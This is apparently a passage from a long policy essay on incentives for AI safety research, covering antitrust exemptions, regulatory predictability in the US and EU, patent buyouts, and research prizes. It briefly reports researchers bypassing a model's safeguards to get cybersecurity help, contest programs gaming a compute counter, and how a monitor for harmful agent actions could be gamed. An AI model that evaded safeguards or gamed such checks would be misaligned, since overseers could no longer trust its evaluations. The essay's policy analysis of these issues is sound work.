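Guidance passes the test if it covers only technical information, because when to install a device is a commercial decision. Its weakness is that the agencies can withdraw it, as they did with their general guidelines.

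Advance clearance depends on what the companies reveal. The carmakers could have submitted their patent agreement, which was lawful on its own, without mentioning their committee's decisions about publication and release. A clearance letter would not have protected undisclosed conduct, but officials might have taken years to discover it. The department could reduce this risk by requiring companies to report later changes, much as the 1982 judgment required carmakers to submit new agreements that restricted publicity.

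Felstead's wider joint-research act would fail the test only if it were carelessly worded. Felstead wants to protect a pause in developing a dangerous product, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed a safeguard and kept selling the product that caused the smog. But a company that wants to delay a safeguard can always claim it needs more testing, and reviewers would need access to the companies' own test results to judge that claim.

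An exemption for sharing information would not have covered an agreement to delay, but it could have made one unnecessary. If each carmaker had known from the shared data that no competitor was about to install the blow-by device, none would have felt pressure to go first. Courts generally don't treat separate decisions to wait as an agreement, so the government would have struggled to win a case. Companies could limit this danger by sharing how a safeguard works but not when they plan to use it.

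A broad exemption for safety cooperation fails the test most clearly, because the carmakers presented their programme as a joint effort to reduce pollution. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request goes further than the narrow waiver Amodei described.

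Some plans for a slowdown would also restrict publication. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga in which, once one model fails a test for dangerous abilities, developers stop work on similar models and don't publish related research during the pause. The publication restriction may be sensible for research that would help others build the dangerous model, but it would be harmful if it also covered new safeguards, as the carmakers' rule did. An exemption for safeguards could protect the pause while leaving every developer free to publish and use its own.

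## Predictable and unpredictable regulation in the United States and the European Union

Some safety research is profitable only if a government later requires it, and in 2026 AI developers had reason to doubt what the United States and the European Union would require. Clear, early rules can lead companies to fund more safety research, as is commonly argued, but companies may also learn from them that nobody will require the research, which would remove the commercial reason to fund it.

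### A testing programme that depends on a future rule

Suppose a developer could spend 10 on a programme to test its models for dangerous abilities. If the government adopts a rule requiring such tests, the programme is worth 16, because the developer can release its models on time. Without the rule, the programme's only benefit is to reassure customers, which is worth 2. The developer considers the two outcomes equally likely.

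| What the developer knows | Invests now | Waits for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of a rule | (16 + 2) / 2 − 10 = −1 | (16 − 10) / 2 = 3, before any cost of delay |
| A rule is coming | 16 − 10 = 6 | 6, before any cost of delay |
| No rule is coming | 2 − 10 = −8 | 0, because it never invests |

If the rule is as likely as not, the developer waits and funds the programme only if the rule arrives. If it knew the outcome in advance, it would still fund the programme only in the half of cases where a rule was coming. Predictability therefore doesn't change its average spending, but the research starts sooner, so the developer can test models it would otherwise have released while waiting.

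Predictability raises spending when a late start is very costly. If starting after the decision cost the developer more than 6, it would run the programme only if it knew in advance that the rule was coming.

Predictability can also lower spending. Suppose a late start is that costly, but the developer thinks a rule is 70% likely. Investing now returns 11.8 on average, so the developer goes ahead, as it would at any probability above about 57%. If the government announced that there would be no rule, the developer would cancel the programme.

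Developers can also be sure that a rule is coming but not know what it will require. Suppose the regulator will choose one of two tests, and a programme built around either test is worth 16 if the regulator chooses that test and 2 if not. Investing now again loses 1 on average. But here, announcing the choice early never leads developers to cancel the research, because the regulator is certain to require one of the tests. The case for predictability is therefore stronger for what a rule requires than for whether it will exist.

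### Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its customers

The values of 16 and 2 in the example are assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines where a company's gains from safety come from, using a model of one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The firms could be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agencies, not the provider, bear any fines and the damage to their reputation.

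The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to pay for itself.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Tsoy measures safety investment by the amount of training data. If a firm has an amount *N* of useful safety data, accidents add *b*/*N*^*β* to the cost of each unit it produces, where *b* is the size of the safety problem and *β* is how quickly this added cost falls with more data. The firm's useful data is *N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the data it collects itself and *n* is the data from the provider. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a firm, such as a travel agency, than the firm's own.

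Each firm has a target for *N* and collects only what it needs to reach that target. When the provider contributes more, the firms contribute less, but the total never falls. Competition raises the firms' target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. However, competition also reduces profits and therefore the gain from investing, so more competition doesn't always produce more safety.

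The provider may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs the provider 12 and is worth 4 to each of five firms, or 20 in total. If the provider can capture half of each firm's gain through higher fees, it would receive only 10, so it doesn't make the improvement. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the 12, but each negotiates alone, and only after the provider has decided. With ten such firms, the provider would receive 20 and go ahead.

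Tsoy then examines what governments could do:

| Policy | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' systems | Raises it if the standard is stricter than what firms would do anyway | Firms may stop using AI if the standard is too strict |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Raises the provider's investment if the standard is strict enough, and never lowers the total | The provider may leave the market if the standard is too strict |
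| Higher fines for accidents | Raises it | Lower profits, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidy to the firms | Raises the total if the firms do some safety training themselves | Costs public money |
| Subsidy to the provider | Raises the total if the firms do none themselves | Costs public money |

The subsidies differ because the firms cut back when the provider does more. If the firms are still collecting their own data, a small subsidy to the provider mostly replaces money the firms would have spent. Once the provider does enough that the firms have stopped collecting data, a subsidy adds to the total. The subsidy could also solve the bargaining problem, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

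A law that only moves part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider does not change anyone's investment in safety, because the provider raises its fees to compensate.

These results depend on the assumptions. Tsoy notes that weak safety regulation can reduce safety in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which has only one customer firm. This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model.

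Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The model also assumes that the government enforces its rules perfectly and that companies know them in advance, so it can't show whether predictability matters. The investment makes one provider's product safer, and Tsoy doesn't consider whether other developers learn anything from it. The model supports the narrower claim that standards, fines and subsidies can make safety work profitable when the market doesn't, and these measures could raise a return of 2 to 16.

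### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

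The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted under the order, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer therefore couldn't look up the threshold and plan its research around it, although the order allowed agencies to share assessments with developers where appropriate. California's and New York's AI laws instead use the computing power used in training, which a developer knows before it begins. This makes their threshold more predictable, but it is also easier to avoid. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that a developer can stay just under a computing threshold, or make a model more dangerous afterwards with further training that uses little computing power.

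On 12 June, seven weeks before the framework was due, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone.

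The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had resorted to export controls only after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

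Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. It had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms in private, so other developers couldn't tell what they would need to do to avoid the same treatment.

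OpenAI's next release suggests that other companies took notice. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned a general release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, and it was still secret when Conner (2026) reviewed it in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for safety research because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

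Critics with different politics called the result a licensing system in all but name. Conner argued in the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the steps together created one, though no single step did. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

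The legal basis is also in doubt. Before the withdrawal, Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully impose licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A Harvard Law Review blog essay describes export-control law as a strained legal basis for the order against Anthropic. In May 2025, the administration had itself repealed a rule that would have added AI models' internal parameters to the list of controlled items.

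In the administration's defence, the executive order left participation voluntary, and OpenAI described its limited release as a response to a request. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. The Center for American Progress article recommends that Congress combine this power with mandatory disclosure and court review. The Atlantic Council also prefers legislation, because a president can undo executive measures as easily as make them.

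On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) analyses the accord with a model that, unlike Tsoy's, includes catastrophe. Each company gains commercially from developing AI faster but bears only part of the added danger. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance to about 54%. If all three slowed to the pace that would be best for them jointly, the chance would be about 4%. Gan bases these figures on assumptions, but they show why devoting more computing power to safety may not be enough if rules leave companies free to race.

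These events could encourage or discourage safety research. A developer that knows a single weakness could cost it weeks of sales has a strong reason to study its safeguards. But it doesn't know how strong those safeguards must be, or whether the government will judge its model by the same standard as a competitor's. It may therefore concentrate on cyberattacks, which have attracted the government's attention, and spend less on dangers that have not yet led to a withdrawal.

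### Fixed dates and a late postponement in the European Union

The EU set its timetable in advance, which gave developers two years to prepare for enforcement. Under the AI Act of 2024, providers of general-purpose models had to comply with their main duties from August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

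The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, turned out to be less predictable. Most were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

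The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so companies had some warning, but they couldn't be sure it would become law in time. Companies that waited saved money that others had spent preparing for the original date. Companies may now take the new dates less seriously. In the earlier example with a costly late start, a developer invests in advance if it is 90% sure of a rule, but not if it is only 50% sure.

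The EU also had good reason to delay, because the technical standards that would explain how to comply weren't ready. Keeping the date would have left companies guessing which tests the authorities would accept. The delay made the timing of the rules somewhat less predictable so that companies would have a clearer idea of what they had to do.

In Tsoy's terms, the high-risk rules apply mostly to the firms that build AI into their services, while the Commission's new powers apply to the provider. Postponing the high-risk rules could also weaken the provider's incentives, because a strict standard for the firms can lead the provider to invest more. This effect concerns the everyday errors that Tsoy studies. The powers over general-purpose models matter more for research on catastrophic risks, and the amendment did not postpone them.

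LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning complete products, and not for the models inside them. A developer that finds a dangerous behaviour in its model could therefore be unsure whether the reporting duty applies, even though it knows when the duty began.

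### Evidence on research spending

Companies seem to dislike the uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in June that some in the industry missed the Biden administration's approach to regulation. But none of these accounts of the American and European events measures whether companies changed their spending on safety research, and frontier developers generally don't publish separate budgets for it.

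Even with data on safety budgets, it would be hard to isolate the effect of regulation. Developers' revenue and the abilities of their models also grew quickly in 2026, and either could have led them to spend more on safety. Counting papers wouldn't solve this, because a company might respond to a threat of withdrawal by doing more research and publishing less of it.

Companies' safety policies are ambiguous evidence of whether regulation leads them to fund safety research. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary. Those companies may have been preparing for laws such as California's or trying to reassure customers. Writing a framework also costs far less than doing the research behind it.

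Medical devices provide better evidence on regulatory uncertainty, because companies need approval before they can sell high-risk devices in the United States. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used about 30 years of data to compare how long the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve the first device of a new kind and later devices of the same kind. Approval took 34% longer for the first device, a difference of 7.2 months.

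Stern estimated that this delay cost a pioneer at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* quotes the calculation, which assumes a development cost of about $94 million and a discount rate of 11.5% a year. Under these assumptions, the delay costs about $6.7 million.

Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel a device was, which suggests that the delay wasn't simply due to the FDA needing longer to understand new technology. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which summarises a talk by Stern, attributes the delay to the FDA being unsure how to judge different kinds of studies and companies not knowing what data to collect. The FDA later published guidance for nine kinds of device on what an application should contain and how it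 would assess it. Approval times for later devices of those kinds fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

The delays may also have discouraged smaller companies from going first. Companies that went first were between 25% and 52% less likely to be short of money than those that followed them.

These findings fit the earlier example of the two possible tests. AI developers and regulators face similar confusion because they don't yet agree on what a good test for dangerous abilities looks like. Published guidance could spare a developer from building a testing programme that regulators later reject. It might help small developers most, since they can least afford to replace one.

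However, Stern measured approval times and which companies entered the market, not research spending. The FDA may also have published guidance for devices it was already learning to assess faster, in which case the guidance had less effect than it appears. Clear rules also may not help equally everywhere, since earlier studies found that regulation gave pioneers an advantage in drugs.

Other research on medical devices shows that a rule's strictness matters separately from its predictability. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA reduced its requirements for certain types of device, companies produced more and better inventions, and severe injuries and malfunctions didn't increase. However, Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, concluded that strict American testing gave doctors and patients valuable information, and that Europe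 would have benefited from more testing. A government could therefore make its rules perfectly predictable and still require too much or too little testing.

Evidence that regulatory delays reduce innovation is limited even for medical devices, which have been regulated for decades. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until 2026, the claim that delays under the EU's device rules had this effect rested mostly on companies' own reports about themselves. AI developers' complaints about unpredictable rules deserve the same caution.

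### When finding a danger triggers the rule

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that limits how predictable AI regulation can be. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. One compromise is to announce in advance that certain restrictions will apply if evidence of a particular danger appears. Developers then know the rule, but they also have a reason to avoid finding evidence that would trigger the restrictions.

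Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 30% chance of revealing a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw early saves the developer 5 in accident costs, so the test is worth 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5, and the developer runs it. If the developer must report any flaw and each report leads to restrictions costing 4, the test is worth 0.3 × (5 − 4) − 1 = −0.7, and the developer skips it. If restrictions follow only when a flaw becomes public, the developer runs the test and keeps the result secret.

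The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows how this could also affect research by outsiders. If reporting a single weakness can take a product off the market, researchers who work with a developer may hesitate to report one. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may become more reluctant to tell each other about jailbreaks, but a competitor might have a commercial reason to go straight to the government. There is no public evidence that any of these effects have occurred.

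Other pressures encourage testing. If a developer avoids testing, others may still find the flaw, and the developer may then face the restrictions without a fix ready. Laws can also require testing, as California's and New York's effectively do by making large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. But a developer can meet this requirement with weak tests, and regulators can't easily tell whether it tested thoroughly enough.

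Regulators could also protect companies that report what they find. If protection reduced the cost of a report from 4 to 1 in the example, the test would be worth 0.3 × (5 − 1) − 1 = 0.2, so the developer would again choose to run it. A regulator could promise not to fine a company for a flaw it reported promptly, and give it a fixed period to repair the flaw before imposing restrictions. The regulator would still need the power to act immediately if the danger were severe.

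In American aviation, pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar waiver for AI could exclude flaws that had already caused serious harm, or that a company had known about and hidden.

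Confidential reporting can keep the public from learning of a danger that the regulator knows about. Until June 2019, American device makers could report some injuries and malfunctions in summaries that the FDA didn't publish. The FDA then ended the programme and released the data. Cunningham and Kao (2024) use this change to study whether companies innovate less when they can no longer withhold bad news, and one of the mechanisms they propose would mainly discourage new entrants. For AI, a regulator could keep a report confidential only until the developer had fixed the flaw, and then publish enough detail for other developers to check their own models.

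## Prizes and patent buyouts as payment for disclosure

Governments and charities can also pay for a safety result once it exists, on condition that the owner releases it. Unlike a grant, which pays for research that may fail, a buyout or prize costs little until someone succeeds. But the payer has to decide what the result is worth, which is difficult if the result is secret. The French government faced this problem in 1839, when it bought an early method of photography.

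### The French purchase of the daguerreotype

By 1837, the artist Louis Daguerre had worked out how to fix the image inside a camera on a silver-coated copper plate. According to Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998), he offered the instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to between 100 and 400 subscribers for 1,000 francs each, but found no buyer. The materials were common, and anyone who learned the method could use it. The interior minister, Duchatel, explained in *Bill Presented to the Chamber of Deputies, France* that a patent would not protect the inventors, so the process would either belong to everyone or remain secret.

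Kremer describes the deal as a patent purchase, but if the minister was right, France bought a secret. That makes the case more relevant to AI developers, which patent few of their safety methods. The documents that Daguerre reprinted in *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing* (1839) show how the government checked the secret before paying for it:

1. Daguerre explained the process in confidence to François Arago, an astronomer and member of parliament, who tested it himself.
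2. Daguerre gave the government a sealed description, and Arago confirmed that it was complete and accurate.
3. Members of parliament could examine the results before they voted, but didn't learn the method.
4. Once the purchase had gone through, the government released the method to the public.

The inventors had asked for 200,000 francs but settled for annual pensions of 6,000 francs for Daguerre and 4,000 for the son of his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce, with half continuing to their widows. At that rate, the state would take 20 years to pay the original sum.

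Photographers quickly adopted Daguerre's process. His manual appeared in a dozen languages within months, and other inventors improved the chemistry and the lenses. Kremer thinks free access probably helped, but nobody can know how fast the process would have spread without it. Free access may also have crowded out a better process. In England, William Fox Talbot charged high fees for a rival process, which photographers abandoned. Twenty years later, they moved to a newer process that, like Talbot's, made prints from negatives. A free safety method could likewise crowd out a better one that developers have to pay for.

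A government may also refuse to pay once it has what it wants. In 1802, South Carolina bought the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had Whitney arrested, though the legislature reversed its decision in 1804. Kremer concludes that governments are more likely to underpay inventors than to waste money on useless inventions. Two purchases are weak evidence for that, but a developer negotiating over a secret would have good reason to want the money set aside in advance.

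### Kremer's auction

Kremer's proposal is meant to set a fair price without relying on officials' judgement. The government holds a sealed-bid auction for a patent among other companies and uses the bids to estimate its value to a private owner. It then offers the patent holder that value times a fixed markup. The holder can refuse and keep the patent. If the holder accepts, the government usually puts the patent in the public domain, but it sells a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder.

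The markup reflects the benefits that patent owners can't collect. Kremer starts from studies suggesting that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the company that does it. Free use would raise the social return by about a quarter, to 2.5 times the private return, because high prices would no longer keep people from using the invention. Kremer also guesses that a quarter of research spending goes to duplicating existing products. Original research would then be worth a third more than the average, which raises the ratio to about 3.33. Kremer mostly assumes a cautious markup of two.

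Suppose the government buys ten patents, each with a private value of $10 million, at a markup of two, and sells one of them.

| | Nine patents made free | One patent sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the owners | $180 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Received from the winning bidder | None | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net public cost | $180 million | $10 million | $190 million |

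Each patent placed in the public domain costs the public about $21 million. Each owner receives $10 million more than the patent would have earned, which makes research more profitable.

The one sale gives companies a reason to bid truthfully. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so a company that values a patent at $10 million does best to bid exactly that. If it bids $13 million and a competitor bids $12 million, it may have to pay $12 million for a patent worth $10 million to it. If it bids $8 million, it may lose to a bid of $9 million and miss a profitable purchase. If the government put every patent in the public domain, bidders would never have to pay, so their bids would give no information about what the patents were worth to them.

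The markup also helps when the owner knows more than the bidders. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $2 million and $18 million, or $10 million on average. Without a markup, if the bid were $10 million, only owners whose patents were worth less than that would sell, and those patents would be worth $6 million on average. Bidders would lower their bids and more owners would refuse, until bids fell to $2 million. With a markup of two, a bid of $10 million leads to an offer of $20 million, which every owner accepts, so bidders can safely bid the average value.

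The main weakness is that patent owners could bribe bidders. If the owner in the first example persuaded three companies to bid $15 million, the government would pay $30 million instead of $20 million. The winning bidder would overpay by $5 million, but only if the government sold that patent. The bidder's average loss would therefore be $500,000, while the owner would gain $10 million, more than enough to cover the bribes. Kremer suggests basing the price on the third-highest bid, so that the owner has to bribe several companies. The government could also reward whistleblowers, cap prices according to past sales, and sometimes make a company suspected of taking a bribe buy the patent at its own bid.

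Kremer recommended starting with medicines, because many companies can make and value a drug and drug patents are effective. Perhaps a private foundation could run a trial first, and if that worked, the government could spend, say, $100 million on buyouts. Kremer warned that the auction would not suit industries with few potential bidders or weak patent protection. Frontier AI has both problems, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and outsiders can rarely detect a stolen training method.

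For such industries, Kremer suggested paying according to how much people use an invention after its release, multiplied by an official estimate of the benefit per use. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* studies how market results can guide the buyout price when inventors may inflate their sales to earn more. Payment by use can also reward useless inventions. In Kremer's example, General Motors could attach a useless piece of metal to a popular Chevrolet and claim a reward for every car sold. An AI developer could similarly add a worthless safeguard to a popular model and claim that millions of people relied on it.

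### Why a secret safety method is harder to buy

A secret is harder to auction than a published patent because bidders must see the secret before they can value it, a problem known as Arrow's disclosure paradox. If a developer auctioned a test for deceptive behaviour, the losing bidders would be the developer's closest competitors, and they would still learn how the test worked.

A fixed markup may be far too low. Suppose a safety test is worth $1 million commercially, cost $10 million to develop and would prevent $100 million of harm to people who aren't customers. A buyout at twice the commercial value would pay the developer $2 million. That might be enough to make it publish a test it already has, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to spend $10 million on the next one. The markup may be too high for a method that makes a chatbot both safer and more useful, since bidders would mostly be paying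 for the usefulness.

An auction fails for some embarrassing findings. If a developer discovers that its own safeguard doesn't work, competitors that use different safeguards may see no value in the finding. But the developer could lose customers by publishing it, and the price would have to cover that loss.

Buying a secret in order to publish it also creates a security risk. If a government publishes a secret method for finding weaknesses in AI models, attackers learn it too, and the government can't undo the disclosure. A patent buyout doesn't add this risk, because attackers can already read the published patent.

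### Evaluators, escrow and staged release

The French purchase suggests ways around some of these problems, though it applies to AI only by analogy. A government could appoint one confidential evaluator, the role Arago played for photography, instead of holding an auction. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI already test unreleased models in confidence and have much of the necessary expertise. The developer would hand over the code and a written description, and the evaluator would try to reproduce the results from these alone, which would reveal whether the developer had left out an essential step.

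Arago, however, was not a neutral judge. He had championed the purchase from the start, persuaded the minister to support it and then presented parliament's report on it. A government buying safety research should separate these roles, for instance by having one body propose purchases and another evaluate them. The evaluator might also be working on similar methods. If it rejected a developer's test and published a similar one a year later, the developer might suspect theft, so an evaluator with no competing research would be safer.

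Even a perfect evaluator can establish only whether a method works and roughly how much harm it might prevent. It can't observe how much the developer gains from keeping the method secret, so the government would still have to negotiate a price, as France did, or announce a fixed offer and see who accepts.

Escrow means leaving something with a third party until both sides have met agreed conditions. Daguerre's sealed description worked in a similar way, except that the buyer held it. For an AI method, an independent party could hold both the description and the money. It would release the money once the evaluator approved the method, and return the description if the sale fell through. This could protect the developer from Whitney's experience and the government from paying for an incomplete method.

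Staged release addresses the risk of misuse. A government could pay $10 million when a developer shares a method confidentially with other frontier developers, and another $10 million when it publishes the method six months later. The other developers could use those six months to fix any weaknesses the method exposed. The contract would need to specify what happens if the evaluator decides that publication is too dangerous. If the developer lost the second payment, it would bear the cost of a decision it didn't control. If it received the payment anyway, the public would pay the full price for a method it never saw, though it would still benefit from safer models.

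### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

A buyout pays for something that already exists, whereas with a prize the funder sets a target in advance and pays whoever reaches it. Kremer argues that prizes give researchers a stronger incentive than grants. But the funder has to know what to ask for, and unclear rules let it avoid paying. In the 18th century, Britain offered £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. The inventor of the chronometer, an accurate ship's clock, had great difficulty claiming the money, although some historians are more sympathetic to the administrators.

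In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a set amount of a product at a set price if someone makes one that meets a specification. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Vaccine makers supplied the doses and kept their patents. A funder that also wants the method published has to make that a separate condition.

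Prizes for more capable AI show how a disclosure condition can work. ARC Prize, a contest of reasoning puzzles, attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025. The best entry scored 24% on the private test, so the grand prize went unclaimed, but the organisers awarded smaller prizes for scores and papers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, 2026) reports that all the winning solutions and papers are open source.

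The timing of a prize's disclosure requirement affects who enters. In a smaller contest in 2025, ARC Prize let entrants keep their methods private until they won, then required them to release the method to accept the money. A winner with a very valuable method could refuse the prize and keep the secret. For its 2026 competition, ARC Prize requires an open licence before it gives entrants their official scores on the private test. Entrants give up secrecy before they know whether they will be paid, which secures more disclosure but may keep the most valuable methods out. The Aletheia's Quest competition releases every entry under an open licence, so other researchers can also learn from the losing ones.

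Prizes can also delay disclosure. Competitors have little reason to share early results or failed approaches while the prize is available, so several teams may repeat the same work. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests smaller awards for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the team shares them.

### How developers could game a safety target

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unrelated to ARC Prize, ran a contest that shows how hard it is to specify a target for safety research. The center worries that a capable model might behave well in every test and still cause harm in rare situations. It therefore wants to predict a network's behaviour from its internal numbers instead of by sampling, which means running the network many times and observing the results.

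AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* poses a simplified version of this problem. Contestants receive small networks with random internal settings and predict the average activity of each neuron in the final layer. Their score is the prediction error multiplied by the share of a computing budget that they use, and lower scores are better. Any share below half counts as half, so that a quick guess can't win just by using little computation. A method that uses half the budget gets the same score as one that uses all of it and has half the error.

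This target is far more precise than "make AI safe", but contestants could still exploit it. The organisers warned that a program could cheat by changing the computation count stored in memory. In the first phase, contestants could also do calculations outside the official counter, though the time these took counted against them instead. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* banned this and listed ways of hiding computation that would lead to disqualification.

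Honest entries also missed the purpose of the contest, because the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling, which the center hoped to replace. For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks from 32 layers of 256 neurons to 16 layers of 1,024, which they expected to help other methods. Changing the target between rounds is reasonable if each round has its own prizes, as it did here. But if a funder changed the target of a single large prize after teams had spent years on it, those teams would have the same complaint as Whitney.

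The Alignment Research Center offers prizes for ideas as well as scores. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves the center's understanding. Judges can therefore reward a good idea that scores badly, but contestants may try to impress the judges instead of solving the problem.

Organisers can make a target harder to game by planting the answer themselves. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a contest in which researchers hid four flaws in an image-recognition model and offered $1,000 for each. Five entries found at least one, and two found all four. Organisers can easily check whether an entry has found a planted flaw, but a method that finds them may miss flaws that arise by accident.

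Another defence is to write the test after entries close. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski did this for a coding prize that offers $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90%. He wanted to prevent companies from training on the answers (Konwinski, 2024). The first round drew 616 teams. Konwinski wrote that the organisers would start collecting the test questions only after the deadline (*K Prize round one closed; what's next*, 2025).

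These lessons apply by analogy to a prize for a monitoring system that catches 95% of an AI agent's harmful actions. A developer could win by flagging almost everything, so the rules would also have to limit false alarms. If the organisers used one known model to produce the harmful actions, the monitor might learn patterns specific to that model instead of signs of harm. The organisers would need new scenarios and several unfamiliar models, and would have to keep both secret until the final test.

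### Proposals and contests for AI safety

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 are more detailed about what to pay for than about how much to pay or what winners must publish. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends prizes and purchase commitments as part of a wider federal programme. It reserves purchase commitments for clear technical goals, such as secure facilities for training large models.

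Oscar Delaney, who led the count of company safety papers described earlier, also prefers targets that engineers can specify. One is a device that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could promise to buy a set number of these devices or offer a prize for a working prototype. Delaney also discusses a grand prize for solving alignment, which a varied panel of safety researchers would award only if they were highly certain that it had been solved, but doubts that one large prize is the best approach.

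| Proposal or contest | Sum | Disclosure terms |
|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon's prizes and purchase commitments | Not specified | Not specified, but companies in a related consortium would keep commercial rights |
| Delaney's purchase commitment for data-centre devices | Not specified | Not specified |
| Delaney's grand prize for alignment | Perhaps billions of dollars | Sharing required only for smaller, intermediate prizes |
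| Alignment Research Center's contest | $150,000 over two phases | Contestants can submit write-ups privately or publish them |

The center gives contestants a small incentive to publish, because public write-ups can also compete for awards that typically range from $500 to $5,000.

Some funders pay partly in advance and partly for results, which helps teams that can't afford to work unpaid. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs offered selected teams $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing to build datasets of lies told by language models, for testing lie detectors. Teams that delivered a dataset meeting an agreed specification could receive another $15,000.

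Delaney argues that prizes suit donors who have made money from AI, because they can keep the prize money invested until someone wins. If their investments double, the same donation pays for twice the prize. One reader objected that contestants can invest too. If everyone expects to double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to them than £1 million today. The advantage exists only if the donor expects higher returns than the contestants.

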